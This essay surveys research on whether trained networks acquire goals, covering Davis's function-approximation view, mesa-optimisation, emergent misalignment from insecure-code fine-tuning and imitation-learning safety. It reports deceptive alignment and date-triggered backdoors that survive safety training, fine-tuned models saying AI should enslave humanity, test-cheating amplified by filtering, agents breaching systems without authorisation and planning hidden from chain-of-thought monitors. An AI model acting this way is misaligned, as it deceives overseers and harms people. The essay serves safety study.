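In *Deep Learning is Function Approximation* (2024), the programmer Zack M. Davis argues that many warnings about AI misdescribe these hazards. He found that the standard textbooks treat deep learning as a branch of statistics, but people who hear that developers "train" a network picture an animal that might turn on its owner.

Davis was responding to a list of reasons why AI could be fatal to humanity, one of which is that training a system to reduce a loss doesn't make the system try to reduce that loss. Davis agrees, but wonders why anybody would expect or want it to. When someone fits a straight line by least squares, the loss determines how the data affect which line is chosen, but the resulting line has no drive to reduce squared errors. As he puts it, "the model is the dataset", so it makes no sense to ask what a loss implies without specifying the data.

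Davis illustrates this with a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The program used Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and corrects the estimate when the outcome differs from the prediction. Earlier versions stored the estimates in a table with a row for every state. That doesn't work when the ball and paddles can be anywhere, because the same state almost never comes up twice. The researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar values to similar states. The program pursues a high score because programmers wrote a rule that picks the action with the highest estimated value.

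Davis therefore thinks danger is more likely to come from agents that people build deliberately, with fitted functions as components. His example is a system that acts in the real world and keeps improving its estimate of how each action affects the balance of a particular bank account. Suppose honest sales would bring in £10,000 and a forged invoice would bring in £50,000. The system will choose honest sales if it wrongly estimates that the forged invoice would bring in only £5,000, but it will commit fraud if its estimates are perfect. This failure happens because the developers chose the wrong function to fit, and it doesn't require a hidden goal or strange generalisation.

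Davis doesn't claim that any of this makes AI safe. He concedes that a fitted function could contain an agent, perhaps at some larger scale, and he has since rejected the idea that "math can't hurt you". He thinks careful designers could fit functions to processes they already trust, and avoid searching so hard that their measure of value stops being reliable. But he doesn't guarantee that careful designs would keep up with less careful ones.

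### Goals learned in training

In the Atari program, people wrote the part that picks the best action. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether training could produce a network that does this kind of search itself. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Good results alone don't show that a network has a goal. If training did produce an optimiser, nobody would have written its objective, which would be whatever happened to work in training.

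They expect varied tasks to make this more likely. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Let N be the number of situations that each need different behaviour. Training can spend its bits on preparing responses to each situation, or on building a network that performs x bits of search whenever it acts. If building that ability costs f(x) bits, each situation gets

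(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², a function chosen only for illustration. With 10 situations, the best value of x is 5, and search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits each situation gets. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and search supplies 50 of the 125 bits. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to think that a network trained on all kinds of work might come to rely on search where a network trained for a single job would rely on stored responses. They also think search becomes easier to learn when a network can save intermediate results, which a chain of thought allows.

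Ngo and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a system plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. They expect training to favour whichever goals are most consistently correlated with reward, including some nobody intended. If supervisors repeatedly reward convincing falsehoods, for example, a system might learn the goal of being convincing. It might also learn to pursue the recorded reward itself, or something useful in many tasks, such as acquiring resources.

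Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from incompetence because improving the agent's abilities can make the problem worse. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions more accurately will get even better at collecting useless keys.

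The most worrying possibility is that a system with a long-term goal, and some knowledge of how developers train it, would behave well during training to keep its goal and get deployed. Ngo and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment in which researchers taught language models to behave well in training and badly once the date in the prompt suggested that training was over. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training, but the experiment doesn't show that this pattern would arise without anyone teaching it.

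Davis and Hubinger's team agree that training determines a network's behaviour only on the training examples. Davis could say that the key collector fitted data in which picking up keys always led to reward. The two sides disagree about whether a network in an unfamiliar situation will give familiar responses or find new ways to achieve a goal it already had.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

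One test would be to block the method a network has always used for a certain kind of task, while leaving open other methods that never appeared in training. If the network keeps trying its old method or does something useless, Davis's picture fits better. If it finds new ways to reach the same outcome, in many kinds of task, a learned goal becomes the better explanation. Researchers would have to run the network without its harness, because a harness that prompts a model to keep trying until it succeeds would produce the same behaviour by design.

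Researchers could also examine the network's internal representations. Hubinger and Ngo's accounts would gain support if altering the representation of some outcome redirected the network's plans in unrelated tasks. In one experiment, Claude chose the word "rabbit" before writing the line that led to it. This is a small example of planning, but planning a rhyme is very different from having a lasting goal. Davis's account would gain support if the effects of new training examples faded predictably as situations became less like those examples.

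### What insecure code teaches a model

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1, given the same training, did so about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

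Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The second result suggests that training selected between rules that fit the same examples. "Write insecure code" fits both insecure datasets, but "harm the person asking" fits only the one where the user didn't want the flaws. The effect also appeared in a base model, so the later training that makes models helpful and harmless isn't its only cause.

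Later work has made the finding look less dramatic. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both of their runs, and both models had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the broad misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill at writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, based on a model with 32 billion parameters, so it may depend on the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to superficial features of the data. It also found that response length mostly explained why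 a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, so someone skimming the training data could easily miss the problem.

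*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for Davis. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training examples, using the model's internal activations before any harmful training. The closer a prompt was, the worse the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. The correlation probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. They also knew what they were looking for, whereas the original result had surprised even specialists.

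Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before the training could predict how the model would score afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, and found no strong example. A function that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless presumably exists, but gradient descent doesn't seem to reach it easily.

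These results create two practical problems. The first is that a test can miss the harm. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt contained something related to coding, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation could underestimate the danger. The second is that inspecting the training data can also miss the harm, despite a saying Davis repeats, that anyone surprised by a network hasn't looked closely enough at its training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and found that training on the rest could still cause misalignment. The behaviour did come from the data, as Davis would say, but nobody would have predicted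 it by reading the numbers.

These findings suggest that training on a narrow set of examples can select a much broader rule than the developers intended. They are not much evidence for learned goals, since Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

### Whether imitators are safer

If behaviour follows the data, a system trained only to imitate people might be fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be imitating people very badly, which training discourages.

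Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that "achieve this as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would", so a network might learn the first and take over the world to ensure success. They reply that even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like taking over the world, and that a predictor has to fit all its data.

Another argument is that a hidden planner inside the imitator could predict people accurately during training while waiting for its chance. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would learn that its outputs affect anything beyond the current calculation, since nothing in training requires it to. They also note that some other part of the network would have to work out what a person would do, leaving the planner only to approve the answer. A constant "yes" could do that just as well, so gradient descent would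 tend to gradually remove the planner and use its parameters for something else. They admit that this second reply depends on the design of the network. The first reply is less secure for language models, because their training text includes explanations of how language models work. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 could already answer many questions about its own training, although knowing such facts isn't the same as acting on them.

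Even a perfect imitator could do serious harm short of extinction. A program that accurately imitates a fraudster will commit fraud, and a company can run a million copies of it at once. An imitator can also imitate poorly in situations that its training data don't cover.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a different kind of non-agent in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with honest estimates of its uncertainty, without pursuing goals. It could help human researchers and screen the actions of other AI systems, blocking any with too high an estimated chance of causing harm. The design would avoid copying human vices. But anyone could turn a good enough predictor into an agent, as in Davis's bank-account system, by repeatedly asking it which action would make the most money and carrying out the answer.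 The proposal's safety therefore depends on how people use the predictor as well as how they train it.

The main objection to relying on either idea is that developers don't stop at prediction. Suppose 1% of human solutions to a programming task cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests. A perfect imitator will also cheat 1% of the time. Suppose the developer then keeps only the solutions that pass the tests, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process with the new model's solutions. If cheating always works and honest attempts pass half the time, the odds of cheating double every round, so the rate rises to 2%, then 4%, and reaches 56% after seven rounds. Every round is ordinary regression on examples, but the examples increasingly reflect what earns reward rather than what people do.

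Cohen and Hutter accept this point. They say their argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burdens on imitators. But today's leading systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning and tools. In 2026, agents from leading laboratories reached real organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These incidents make Davis's guess that danger would come from agents people build on purpose more plausible, but they don't by themselves show whether the networks had learned goals of their own.

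### If existing methods are not enough

What researchers have learned about how language models fail is most useful if highly capable AI is a larger or better-trained language model. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that it won't be. On this view, language models won't plot against people because they can't plan secretly over long periods, and for the same reason they will never match people at inventing new fields of science. Developers are trying to remove that limitation, and if they succeed, they will also remove what makes the models safe. The essay warns in particular that someone could make what looks like a small change to a familiar design and keep assuming that the old evidence of safety applies.

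This is a good reason not to treat the safety record of one kind of system as evidence about another. But the essay assumes that a capable system must plan out of sight. Commenters replied that a highly capable system might plan only in its written chain of thought, where people could read it. One put the chance that AI could automate research without any serious hidden planning at around 15%. Another thought it much more likely, because a transformer can do only limited sequential work in a single pass. Both estimates should now be lower, because GPT-6 Astra can solve problems in a single pass, with nothing written down, that would take a person many minutes. Solving a short mathematics problem in one pass is still much easier than plotting in one, so reading the chain of thought remains worthwhile. But developers have less reason than they did in 2023 to assume that it contains all the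 planning that matters.
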